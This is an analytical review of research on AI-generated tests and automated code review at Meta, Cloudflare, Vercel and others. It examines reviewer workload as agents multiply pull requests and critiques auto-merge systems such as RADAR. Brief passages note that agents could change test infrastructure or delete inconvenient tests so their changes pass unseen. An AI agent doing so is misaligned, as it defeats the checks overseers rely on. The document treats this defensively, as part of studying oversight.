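Meta uses language models to plant fewer faults, chosen for a particular concern. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system called ACH that starts from an ordinary written description. At the shop, an engineer might write that customers must never see the staff discount code. ACH would then proceed as follows:

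1. A language model plants a fault of this kind in the code, such as including the staff code in a receipt.
2. ACH keeps the fault only if the program still builds and passes all existing tests, which means that nothing would currently catch it.
3. A model discards faults that it thinks make no difference to the program's behaviour.
4. A model writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version. ACH runs the test on both versions to confirm this, and an engineer reviews it like any other proposed change.

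In late 2024, Meta used ACH to generate privacy tests for 10,795 classes from products including WhatsApp and Instagram. ACH introduced 9,095 faults that the existing tests missed, judged 4,660 of them real changes in behaviour, and generated 571 tests. A rule accepting only tests that raise line coverage would have rejected 277 of these tests, even though each caught a fault that no earlier test could.

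Engineers on Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. Meta had already screened some of the tests by hand, which may have raised the acceptance rate. That rate suggests that the tests were useful in general, though less so for privacy, which was what Meta had asked about. It doesn't show that the tests prevented any real bugs, because ACH had planted the faults they caught.

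All of ACH's tests pass on the existing code, so they protect its present behaviour, including any mistakes. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that generates tests meant to fail on a new change. A model reads the proposed change, infers what the engineer intended and lists ways the change could go wrong. The system plants those faults in the old code, writes tests that catch them, then runs the tests on the proposed change. If a test passes on the old code but fails on the new, the change has altered some behaviour, perhaps by mistake.

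Most such changes are intentional, so rules and language models first filter out likely false alarms. In autumn 2025, Meta sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether the new behaviour was what they wanted. Eight confirmed a bug, and Meta judged that four of the eight bugs would have caused serious failures. The other 33 messages were false alarms, but each took an engineer only a few minutes to dismiss. Engineers can say what a code change was meant to do, which neither the old code nor the new code contains.

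Meta (2026) presents just-in-time testing as a way to test code when agents produce it faster than teams can maintain tests for it, since nobody has to keep the tests afterwards. InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) overstates the result, because the factor of four refers to how often a generated test failed on a new change, before anyone had checked whether the failure was a bug. Counted by change instead of by test, the best new method found at least one such failure in 7.9% of changes, compared with 3.6% for the best older method. Becker and colleagues don't report how many bugs in the same changes the tests missed.

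## Can reviewers keep up with the agents?

A test suite can catch a wrong return date, but it won't detect that a new function for calculating return dates duplicates one the online shop already has. Human reviewers often point out problems like this, but doing so takes time, and agents give them more pull requests to read.

### What code review is for

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises research that found code review mostly does things other than catch bugs. In 2009, Mäntylä and Lassenius found that most of the defects reviewers caught made code harder to understand or change, but didn't affect what it visibly did. In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird found that reviews at Microsoft spread knowledge of the code, kept teams aware of each other's work and produced alternative solutions.

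Suppose an agent adds gift cards to the shop by copying the code for store credit. A reviewer might suggest treating a gift card as store credit that someone else paid for, so the team doesn't have to maintain two systems. The reviewer could also fix the change later if the engineer who requested it is on holiday, having already read the code. By approving the change, a named colleague also takes responsibility for releasing it. This probably matters more when an agent wrote the code, because the engineer who requested it may not have read it.

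Review may also prevent some faults. Farrag cites studies that link low review coverage and reviewers' lack of expertise in the code to more defects after release. These are correlations found in code that people wrote.

### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

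Some of this increase may have had other causes. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after adopting an AI tool, and compared this with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. For example, if one developer's output rises by 50% while those colleagues' output rises by 20%, the estimated effect is 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, or a 25% gain. By this method, output at the company rose by about 12% on adoption and kept growing with use, for a total gain of 46% at April 2026 usage levels.

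Developers chose when to adopt AI, so some may have changed their working habits at the same time. The average effect over the whole period ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. However, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Across the company, pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. These figures imply roughly the following counts for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

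| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| none | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. But nearly nine in ten of the additional pull requests got no human comment, and the number with no human review rose about ninefold. Over the same period, the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

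The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month while silently approving twice as many as before. That looks more like a shortage of time than an improvement in the code, although reviewers can read carefully without commenting, and the AI reviewers may already have made some of the points that people would have raised. Vercel, a web-hosting company, also found that many of its human approvals carried no comment.

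Careful review also remained slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. This figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall times recovered because more changes skipped this kind of review, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically.

The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures could miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A merge is also weaker evidence of quality when the review before it is more lenient. The share of reverts fell partly because all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, while reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold.

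He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound on what a typical company could expect, because the company they studied had no limit on AI spending and many new repositories. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

In public projects, too, the heaviest users of agents get little review of their code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. But in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, only about half of these people's pull requests had a human review, so agents can't explain the whole gap.

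*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The reverse was true for pull requests that people wrote without AI help. A newcomer working with an agent may know the least about the project, so a reviewer's knowledge would be most useful on these pull requests.

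### Why more code can yield little more software

After a pull request is merged, more has to happen before people use the software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

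The further a measure was from typing code, the less it grew. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three kinds of tool.

| Measure | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related edits) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. An agent can write a feature overnight, but someone still has to review it and decide when to release it. If those people have no more time than before, most of the additional code waits or goes unused.

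How much this limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between the output of earlier stages and the human work that follows, which is low. Take a simplified case with a single stage, where code C and human work H count equally and both start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 gives

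output = (½ C⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If C rises to 2.8 and human work doubles, output rises to 2.27 times its original level. Once agents have made code plentiful, a team therefore gains far more from additional review time than from additional code. The team can also reduce the human work each change needs, as the company that He and colleagues studied did.

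Releases are an imperfect measure of output because a team that releases monthly can put more into each one. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them. The study relies mostly on public repositories and doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, although the researchers found no difference in trend between adopters and their matches before adoption.

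### Cloudflare's review agents

Companies can reduce reviewers' workload by having an agent read each change first. At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, engineers often waited hours for a first review. The company tried giving a model the changed lines and asking it to find bugs, but the model reported errors that didn't exist and suggested adding error handling that was already there. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the system that replaced this attempt.

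Up to seven specialised agents examine a pull request, covering areas such as security, performance, documentation and the company's engineering rules. Their prompts list what to ignore. The security agent, for example, mustn't report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. The agents rate each finding as a suggestion, a warning or critical. A critical finding is one that would cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit.

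A coordinating agent then removes duplicates, checks doubtful findings against the code, and posts one comment. It approves a change that has only suggestions, or a few warnings that pose no risk to production. If several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, it withdraws any approval it gave earlier. A critical finding blocks the merge. Engineers can override the system by commenting "break glass", for example to ship an urgent fix.

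Small changes get fewer agents. A change of ten lines or fewer usually gets one general reviewer and the coordinator, while anything that touches login or encryption code gets the full set. (By line count alone, the shop's edit to its discount codes would get the smallest review.)

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 pull requests. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds. Reviews cost $1.19 each on average, or about $3.25 per pull request, because the agents review most changes again after the engineer pushes corrections.

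Cloudflare doesn't report how often the system blocked a merge. Its breakdown by reviewer includes 7,425 critical findings. If each were in a different pull request, about 15% of pull requests would have one. The true share may well be lower, because the agents repeat unfixed findings in later reviews. The figures also need some caution, because the breakdown adds up to about 145,000 findings, while the stated total is 159,103.

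Engineers used the override 288 times, on 0.6% of pull requests. Cloudflare is proud of this number, but it doesn't show how often the agents were right. If the system blocked 15% of pull requests, engineers overrode at most about 4% of the blocks, but if it blocked 2%, they could have overridden up to 30%. Some overrides may have been for urgent fixes, before the agents had found anything. Engineers also may not need the override to dismiss a finding, because the system treats it as resolved if they reply "won't fix".

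Although the system posts approvals, Cloudflare says that with current models it isn't a replacement for human review. The agents often lack the reasons behind a design, and they can't verify that every program that uses a changed interface has adapted to it. They also miss some faults that depend on timing, like the double payment with store credit. In a later post, Cloudflare says that breaches of its approved engineering standards produce only recommendations. Once the company enforces a standard, a breach of a mandatory rule can make the reviewer withhold approval or block the merge.

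### Do changes fare worse with only AI review?

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) examined 3,109 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. Their main comparison covers pull requests that had comments but no formal decision from a reviewer. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only review agents had commented on, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on.

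This gap doesn't show that AI review caused fewer pull requests to merge. People may ignore a pull request that looks hopeless, while a review agent can comment on it automatically. Suppose a project gets 60 promising pull requests and 40 poor ones, and merges 80% of the promising ones and 20% of the poor ones regardless of who comments. People comment on 50 promising and 10 poor ones, and only a review agent comments on the rest. The project then merges 70% of the pull requests with human comments and 35% of those with only agent comments.

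Some evidence supports this explanation. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) analysed 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the same dataset and found that getting at least one review was the strongest correlate of merging. They suggest that reviewers put their effort into changes that look viable. The coding agent matters too, since projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests but only 43% of GitHub Copilot's. If review agents were more often the only commenters on Copilot's changes, that alone would widen the gap.

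The merge rate is also a poor measure of a review, because a good reviewer sometimes stops a bad change. A project could measure review better by randomly choosing which pull requests a person reviews and then counting the faults that reach users.

Chowdhury and colleagues also attribute the lower merge rate to unhelpful comments. They looked at the 98 pull requests that only review agents had commented on and that were closed without merging. In 60% of these, fewer than about a third of the comments mentioned a serious problem, such as a crash or a security flaw, as judged mainly by keywords. But they didn't apply the same measure to human comments or to merged changes, where the comments could have been just as unhelpful. Also, the most frequent commenter was GitHub's security scanner, which has a much narrower job than a general reviewer.

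Other research gives a better reason to doubt review agents' comments. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a large study in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of the agents' comments. Some of the ignored comments may have been correct, but they didn't improve the code.

### What reviewers know about the rest of the code

Farrag measured how often human reviewers mention existing code outside the change they are reviewing. In one project, an agent had edited documentation about evaluating data, and a reviewer suggested giving more prominence to another function that people used more often for the task. That function was in a file the agent hadn't touched.

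Farrag found that 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories named code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the program that counted them looks for names and would miss a comment such as "we already have a helper for this". In larger repositories, a single change contains less of what a reviewer needs to know. Each tenfold increase in the number of code files raised the odds that a comment named outside code by about 35%, which would take a share of 6.5% to about 8.6%.

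Human pull requests in 1,845 of the same repositories showed a similar pattern. Farrag found a small difference, just within the limit set in advance as negligible, and doesn't consider it firm evidence that agents differ from people. Many of the agents' pull requests came from the accounts of developers who often worked in the repository. Those developers could have told the agent about existing code or corrected its work before submitting it, so an agent working alone might need more of this help. The study counts only comments that people wrote, and misses any advice that reviewers were too busy to give.

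## How does Meta merge changes that no person has reviewed?

Meta lets automated review replace human review for some changes. It calls the system RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review ("diff" is Meta's word for a pull request). Cloudflare's review agents also post approvals, but the company doesn't treat them as a replacement for human review.

Meta built RADAR because it was short of reviewers. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change merged by a person had 105.9% more significant lines of code than a year earlier. The number of changes per developer per month also rose by 51%, and agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. Together, the two figures imply about three times as much code per developer (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within a day was falling, and some large groups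 had thousands of changes waiting.

RADAR identifies changes that are safe enough to merge without a human reviewer. A change must pass every stage that applies to it. If it fails one, it goes to a person for review.

### The stages of RADAR

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them.

| Source of the change | What has to earn trust | Usual risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | the codemod, which people vet once | none |
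| Codemod that uses a language model | the codemod's set-up and each change | P20 |
| RACER, Meta's maintenance agent | the type of task and each change | P20, or P50 for task types with a good record |
| Person | the author and each change | P5 |

RADAR always excludes changes to open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), and code that needs additional reviews. For changes written by people, it also excludes drafts, changes that a reviewer has already rejected, and changes that touch certain files or contain certain phrases. The author must have a suitable role or a record of recent changes, and must belong to an on-call rotation (a group whose members take turns responding to failures).

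The next check is the Diff Risk Score, a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Its thresholds are percentiles, so only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk qualify at P5, and the lowest 50% qualify at P50.

A language model then reads the change. It looks for kinds of edit that Meta considers safe, such as removing dead code, adding logging or correcting comments, and for signs of risk, such as a bug, a security flaw or a large structural change. It can accept the change only if it finds no sign of risk and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes rated 8 or higher turned out to be faulty, so it's hard to know how reliable the rating is.

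The change must also pass checks that don't rely on a language model. Adams and colleagues say little about these checks, but human-written changes need acceptable CI results. A change from an agent or codemod then waits for a set delay, during which a person can reject it. The protection this gives depends on whether anyone looks at the change. The paper doesn't report the length of the delay or the number of objections.

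If a human-written change passes the checks, its author can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria and cancels the later review if the change meets them. The author can still choose to wait for a colleague's review before merging.

Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. One has relaxed the threshold for automated changes so far that the risk score hardly filters them, and relies on the language model instead. (Adams and colleagues also give P20 and P50 as thresholds in that organisation, without explaining how the two fit together.)

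### What the risk score can predict

Meta developed the score for code freezes, periods such as the winter holidays when Meta blocks most merges to avoid incidents. In an earlier system, experts listed the riskiest parts of the codebase. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* that blocking every change to those parts would have stopped 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of incidents. A statistical model that blocked the same number of changes would have caught 60.8% of incidents.

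That model used facts about a change, such as how many files it touched and whether any of them had been involved in an earlier incident. It didn't use the code itself, so it might flag a harmless edit to a comment because the file had been involved in an incident before. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) therefore trained language models on past changes, each labelled 1 if it had caused an incident and 0 if it hadn't. Each model reads a new change's title, test plan and edited lines, and the probability it gives to label 1 is the risk score.

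They tested the models on about 181,000 later changes, of which roughly 0.17% had caused an incident.

| Changes blocked | Incidents caught by the statistical model | Incidents caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The score ranks changes well enough to be useful during a code freeze. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that during one event in 2024, engineers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with little effect on production.

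A low score may not mean that a change is safe to merge without review. Peer review was part of Meta's normal process when engineers wrote the changes in the training data, so the model learned which changes caused incidents after a colleague had looked at them. If reviewers regularly caught mistakes in some kind of change, few of those mistakes would have reached production, and the model would have learned to give that kind of change a low score.

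### RACER and its record

RACER, one of the main sources of automated changes for RADAR, does maintenance work that engineers tend to put off. *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* (Mockus, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how other tools search the codebase for unused code, outdated functions and overly complicated logic, and how RACER turns the results into tasks. It follows a runbook for each task, which is a structured prompt for one kind of job. Meta had more than 500 runbooks. RACER edits the code, compiles it and tries again if something fails, and a review agent checks the result.

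During that nine-month study, a person still had to review every RACER change. Engineers faced what Mockus and colleagues call a "wall of diffs", and Meta planned incentives for reviewing them. Changes that merged exactly as RACER wrote them took engineers 4% as much time as an ordinary change, but they made up only 35% of the RACER changes that merged. Adams and colleagues later put the share that merged without human revisions at 59%, though they may have counted differently from Mockus and colleagues. They also reported that RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week.

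Each runbook must qualify for RADAR separately, based on its changes over the previous 60 days. None can have caused an incident, few can have been reverted or rejected by reviewers, and enough must have merged to make the record meaningful. A daily cap, between 10 and 2,000 changes, stops one runbook from flooding the system. A denylist permanently bars runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. RADAR also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that agents don't change the test infrastructure without a person seeing the change.

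A runbook's record of no incidents can be weak evidence that it is safe, because incidents are rare. If RACER's 3,000 weekly changes were spread evenly over 500 runbooks, each runbook would merge about 50 changes in 60 days. A runbook that caused incidents at the 0.17% rate in Abreu and colleagues' data would have a 92% chance of causing none in 50 changes (0.9983⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). Being 95% confident that a runbook's rate is below 0.17% would take about 1,800 changes without an incident. Some busy runbooks will reach this number, but Adams and colleagues don't disclose the minimum they require. Reverts and rejections are probably more informative for a small runbook because they happen more often.

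A new runbook's first record also comes from changes that people were still reviewing. The rule on rejections partly accounts for this. But if a reviewer asks RACER to correct a change and then accepts it, the record may look as good as if the first version had been right.

### Two changes on their way through

Suppose a search tool finds a function that formats receipts for a product Meta has closed, and nothing seems to call it. RACER deletes the function, then builds and tests the program. The runbook for dead code has merged 2,500 changes in 60 days without an incident, so its threshold is P50. The change scores at the 12th percentile, which is within that threshold, and the language model classifies it as dead code removal with a confidence of 9. The runbook hasn't reached its daily cap, and none of the fixed exclusions apply. Nobody objects during the delay, so the change merges.

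That is probably the right result. It would be wrong if another program assembled the function's name while running, because the search tool could miss that call. A test might reveal the problem, but a reviewer could easily overlook it.

Suppose an engineer edits four lines of the code that calculates tax on advertisers' invoices. If the financial-reporting rules cover that code, the change goes straight to a reviewer, whatever its score. Otherwise, the score may still prevent an automatic merge. The file belongs to a critical service and was involved in an incident last year, so the change might score at the 97th percentile, far above P5. The language model can't override this, even if it rates the four lines as correct.

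A riskier case is sensitive code that nobody has marked as sensitive. The online shop's edit to its discount codes changes one comparison in one file. If that file had never been involved in an incident, the edit could get a low risk score. The language model would have no information about the staff discount, so it would rate the edit as a sensible improvement. RADAR's reviewer can accept changes to a program's behavior if it rates them correct and low-risk, so an edit like this could be merged without a person reviewing it.

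### Safer changes or safer merging?

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, merged 331,720 of them and reached 25,000 reviews a day. Adams and colleagues report that the changes RADAR reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. They conclude that this kind of automation can relieve reviewers "without compromising production safety during incremental rollout".

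The comparison can't establish that, because RADAR deliberately picks the safest changes. Suppose that, with human review, safe changes cause 1 incident per 100,000 changes and all other changes cause 100. If a company then stops reviewing the safe changes and their rate doubles to 2, it is now one fiftieth of the rate for other changes. This is the same ratio as in Meta's results, even though dropping review doubled the incidents from safe changes.

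Abreu and colleagues' data give some idea of how much selecting safer changes can lower the incident rate. The safer half of changes, ranked by risk score, caused between 11.5% and 15.4% of incidents, depending on the model, so the riskier half's incident rate was between five and eight times as high. All these changes came from a process that included human review, so sorting by risk score alone produced that gap. RADAR also excludes sensitive code, uses stricter thresholds for many changes and favours routine maintenance, which could plausibly account for much of the rest.

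Mockus and colleagues faced the opposite problem in their study of code freezes. Changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause an incident, probably because engineers ask for extra reviewers when a change looks dangerous, not because review causes incidents. The researchers decided they couldn't use a model that seemed to imply that cutting review or testing would reduce risk. RADAR's results likewise don't show that leaving out review is harmless.

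The rates may also look low because Adams and colleagues calculate them per change that RADAR reviewed, and RADAR merged only 62% of those changes. The rest went to people, who may have abandoned some. An abandoned change can't cause an incident or need a revert, but it still counts in the denominator. If every revert and incident came from changes that RADAR merged, their revert rate would be 0.54 times that of other changes (⅓ ÷ 0.62), and their incident rate would be about one thirty-first that of other changes instead of one fiftieth. These are upper limits if the rates for other changes count only merged ones, which the paper doesn't make clear. It also doesn't break down the results by source, so mechanical edits by fixed codemods may have improved the average.

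Meta relaxed one of its thresholds from P25 to P50 during the rollout. Adams and colleagues write that this let RADAR approve more changes without making production less safe. They report that RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes afterwards, but they don't give the earlier rate. They also publish revert and incident rates only for all 535,290 changes together, so the rates before and after the threshold was relaxed can't be compared.

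The largest claim about speed is impossible as stated. The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", but a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. Perhaps human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, in which case RADAR's changes took about 23% as long (1 ÷ 4.3), a reduction of 77%. The paper doesn't give the times needed to check this. It also reports a 35% reduction in the time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review. Selection affects both figures, because RADAR handles simpler changes, which people also tend to review faster.

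### What Meta says in its defence

Adams and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They write that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random and that other rules may have changed during the rollout, so they can't treat the results as estimates of cause and effect. They also point out that reverts and incidents are imperfect measures of faults, and that the cause can be hard to identify when several changes merge close together. Their main answer is that they introduced RADAR gradually, monitored the outcomes, and can pause it for any use that causes an incident.

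According to a footnote, domain experts examined all the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, though the wording is unclear. This is more direct evidence than the comparison of rates, which can't show what would have happened with review. The judgement is somewhat surprising, because people who already know about a failure often think the fault should have been obvious. But Adams and colleagues don't say how the experts made these judgements or how many incidents there were, and the footnote doesn't cover reverts or code that became harder to maintain.

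Review also spreads knowledge of the code. Adams and colleagues claim that a network analysis found the current trade-off between speed and shared knowledge favourable, but they don't report the analysis. They warn that the balance may shift as RADAR handles more kinds of code change.

### A fairer comparison

Meta could compare each change that RADAR merged with a human-reviewed change of the same type, size and risk score. It could also check whether faults became more common among changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, some of which no longer needed human review after the threshold was relaxed. Either comparison would be better than the published one, but could still miss differences that engineers notice and that aren't in the data.

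A randomised trial would deal with those too. Meta would randomly send half of the changes that passed every RADAR check to a human reviewer and merge the other half as it does now. It would then count the incidents, reverts and later repairs in each group.

Mockus and colleagues explain that controlled experiments are rare in this field because a serious incident can be extremely expensive. That is a good reason not to remove review at random, but the proposed trial would only add review to changes that Meta already merges without it. Meta has also randomised review before. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. The trial's design had two parts, an extra reviewer with suitable expertise and a warning if the author tried to merge without resolving the risk. The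 share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. The trial measured risk scores and reviewers' behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the extra review prevented incidents.

Incidents would be the hardest outcome to study because they are so rare. If ordinary changes cause them at a rate of 0.17% and RADAR's changes at a fiftieth of that, a trial would need about 700,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of RADAR's rate. Reverts should be easier to study. If review by people kept the revert rate at 1% and it would otherwise be 1.2%, about 43,000 changes in each group would be enough to detect the difference. At its peak rate, RADAR could supply enough changes for both groups in about a week, though people would have to review half of them.

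Meta could make a stronger argument by comparing the incidents that human review would prevent with the time it would take. On the same assumptions, RADAR's 535,290 changes would have caused about 18 incidents, so review could have prevented at most those 18. At five minutes per review, reading the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged would have taken more than 27,000 hours, or at least 1,500 hours for each incident prevented. Many companies would accept the incidents and have their engineers spend those hours on riskier changes. This argument works even if selection explains the whole gap, because it doesn't depend on why the merged changes cause so few incidents. But the 0.17% comes from one part of Meta in 2023, and the company hasn't published the actual number of incidents or how much damage they did.

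## How do Vercel, Intercom and Customer.io let an AI system approve changes?

Meta trained its risk score on thousands of its own past changes. Most companies have far fewer incidents to learn from, so those that let AI approve changes tend to give a general-purpose language model rules that their engineers have written. The software companies Vercel, Intercom and Customer.io have described how they do this. Vercel uses the model to assess how much harm a mistake in the change could do, Intercom uses it to look for mistakes, and Customer.io does some of both.

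### Vercel sorts changes by risk

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* is about a single codebase that holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and customer dashboards. The codebase gets more than 400 pull requests a week, and until recently a person had to approve each one. Pull requests took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review. Over half of the human approvals came without a comment, and 18% of pull requests were rubber-stamped in under five minutes. Vercel concluded that most of this waiting didn't protect anyone.

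In the new system, Google's Gemini model reads each pull request's title, description and changed lines, and labels it HIGH or LOW risk. HIGH covers changes to login, payments, security, infrastructure and data integrity. LOW covers styling, documentation, tests, restructured code, and features that are switched off. The model has to quote lines from the change as evidence and explain its reasoning before it gives the label. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so if the label came first, the quotes could only justify a decision the model had already made.

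Two fixed rules override the model. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always rated HIGH, and any change to a path with a designated code owner needs human review.

Vercel prefers false alarms because a wrong HIGH leads to one unnecessary review, while a wrong LOW lets risky code ship without review. The model labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes HIGH, compared with 0.2% of styling changes. The other 8% of security changes can merge without a reviewer unless one of the fixed rules catches them. Some are probably harmless, such as a corrected comment in the login code, but Vercel doesn't say how many. Engineers can click a link to report a wrong label, but the person most likely to see a wrong LOW is the author, who benefits from the quick merge.

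A LOW label doesn't mean the code is correct. The correctness of an unreviewed change depends on its author, the tests and any comments from other tools. So it's rather odd that Vercel treats changes to tests as low-risk, because a pull request that deletes an inconvenient test could merge without anyone looking at it. Meta keeps maintenance tasks with "test" in their names out of RADAR for this reason.

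The model might label the online shop's edit to its discount codes HIGH if it classifies discount codes as payments, or LOW if it treats the edit as just a small change to how the program compares text.

### Three phases and three reasons to stop

Vercel gave the model power gradually.

1. The model labelled every pull request, but the label appeared only as an informational check and had no effect. The team spent about three weeks revising the prompt until the labels agreed well enough with its own assessments.
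2. The system posted each label and its reasoning as a comment, so engineers could dispute it.
3. The system began approving LOW changes, which satisfied branch protection. HIGH changes got a warning and still needed a person's approval. Authors could ask for a review of any change.

Before starting, the team agreed to end the experiment if the revert rate exceeded 5.1%, three times its usual 1.7%, if rollbacks (returns to an earlier deployed version) exceeded 7.2 a week, or if engineers turned against the system. Limits set in advance are harder to explain away later, but the revert limit was loose because the usual 1.7% includes risky changes. Among low-risk changes that people reviewed during the experiment, the rate was 0.39%, so the revert rate for low-risk changes could have risen more than tenfold without reaching 5.1%. Vercel also mentions a stricter threshold of 1% for the changes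 that skipped review.

### What 671 changes can show

During the experiment, 671 low-risk changes skipped review, and the team reverted none of them. It reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. Vercel concludes that skipping review "made no measurable difference".

With no reverts in 671 changes, the underlying revert rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.6%. That is the upper 95% limit of the Wilson interval, a common measure of uncertainty. For zero reverts in n changes, the limit is z² ÷ (n + z²), where z is 1.96, which gives 3.84 ÷ 674.84 here. A revert rate of 1% or more is therefore unlikely for changes of this kind.

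The revert data are much weaker evidence about whether review helps. The same method gives a revert rate of 0.1% to 1.4% for the reviewed changes, which includes most of the range for the others (0% to 0.6%). There were only two reverts in total, both among the reviewed changes. If review had no effect, both would still have fallen in that group about 19% of the time (513/1,184 × 512/1,183).

Suppose review keeps the revert rate at 0.4% and skipping it raises the rate to 0.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the team would need the following number of changes in each group:

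n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.008 × 0.992) ÷ (0.008 − 0.004)² ≈ 5,800

Vercel had about a tenth of that. Even if all 400 weekly pull requests were low-risk, it would take 29 weeks to collect enough. The comparison also has the same selection problem as Meta's results, because authors chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed and may have picked the ones they were unsure about.

The 58% in the title is hard to reconcile with the rest of the post. People still reviewed 43% of low-risk changes, so at most 57% of those skipped review. 58% of all pull requests could have skipped review only if almost none were high-risk, but Vercel analysed 261 high-risk pull requests in one stage. The 58% may be a later figure, or it may cover only low-risk changes.

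The evidence that the system saved time is better. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. Some of that increase may be due to the warning on the pull request, which describes what to worry about, but that would be a benefit too. But the share of high-risk changes that reviewers rubber-stamped hardly changed (12.4% before, 11.9% after), although they had less than half as many pull requests to review.

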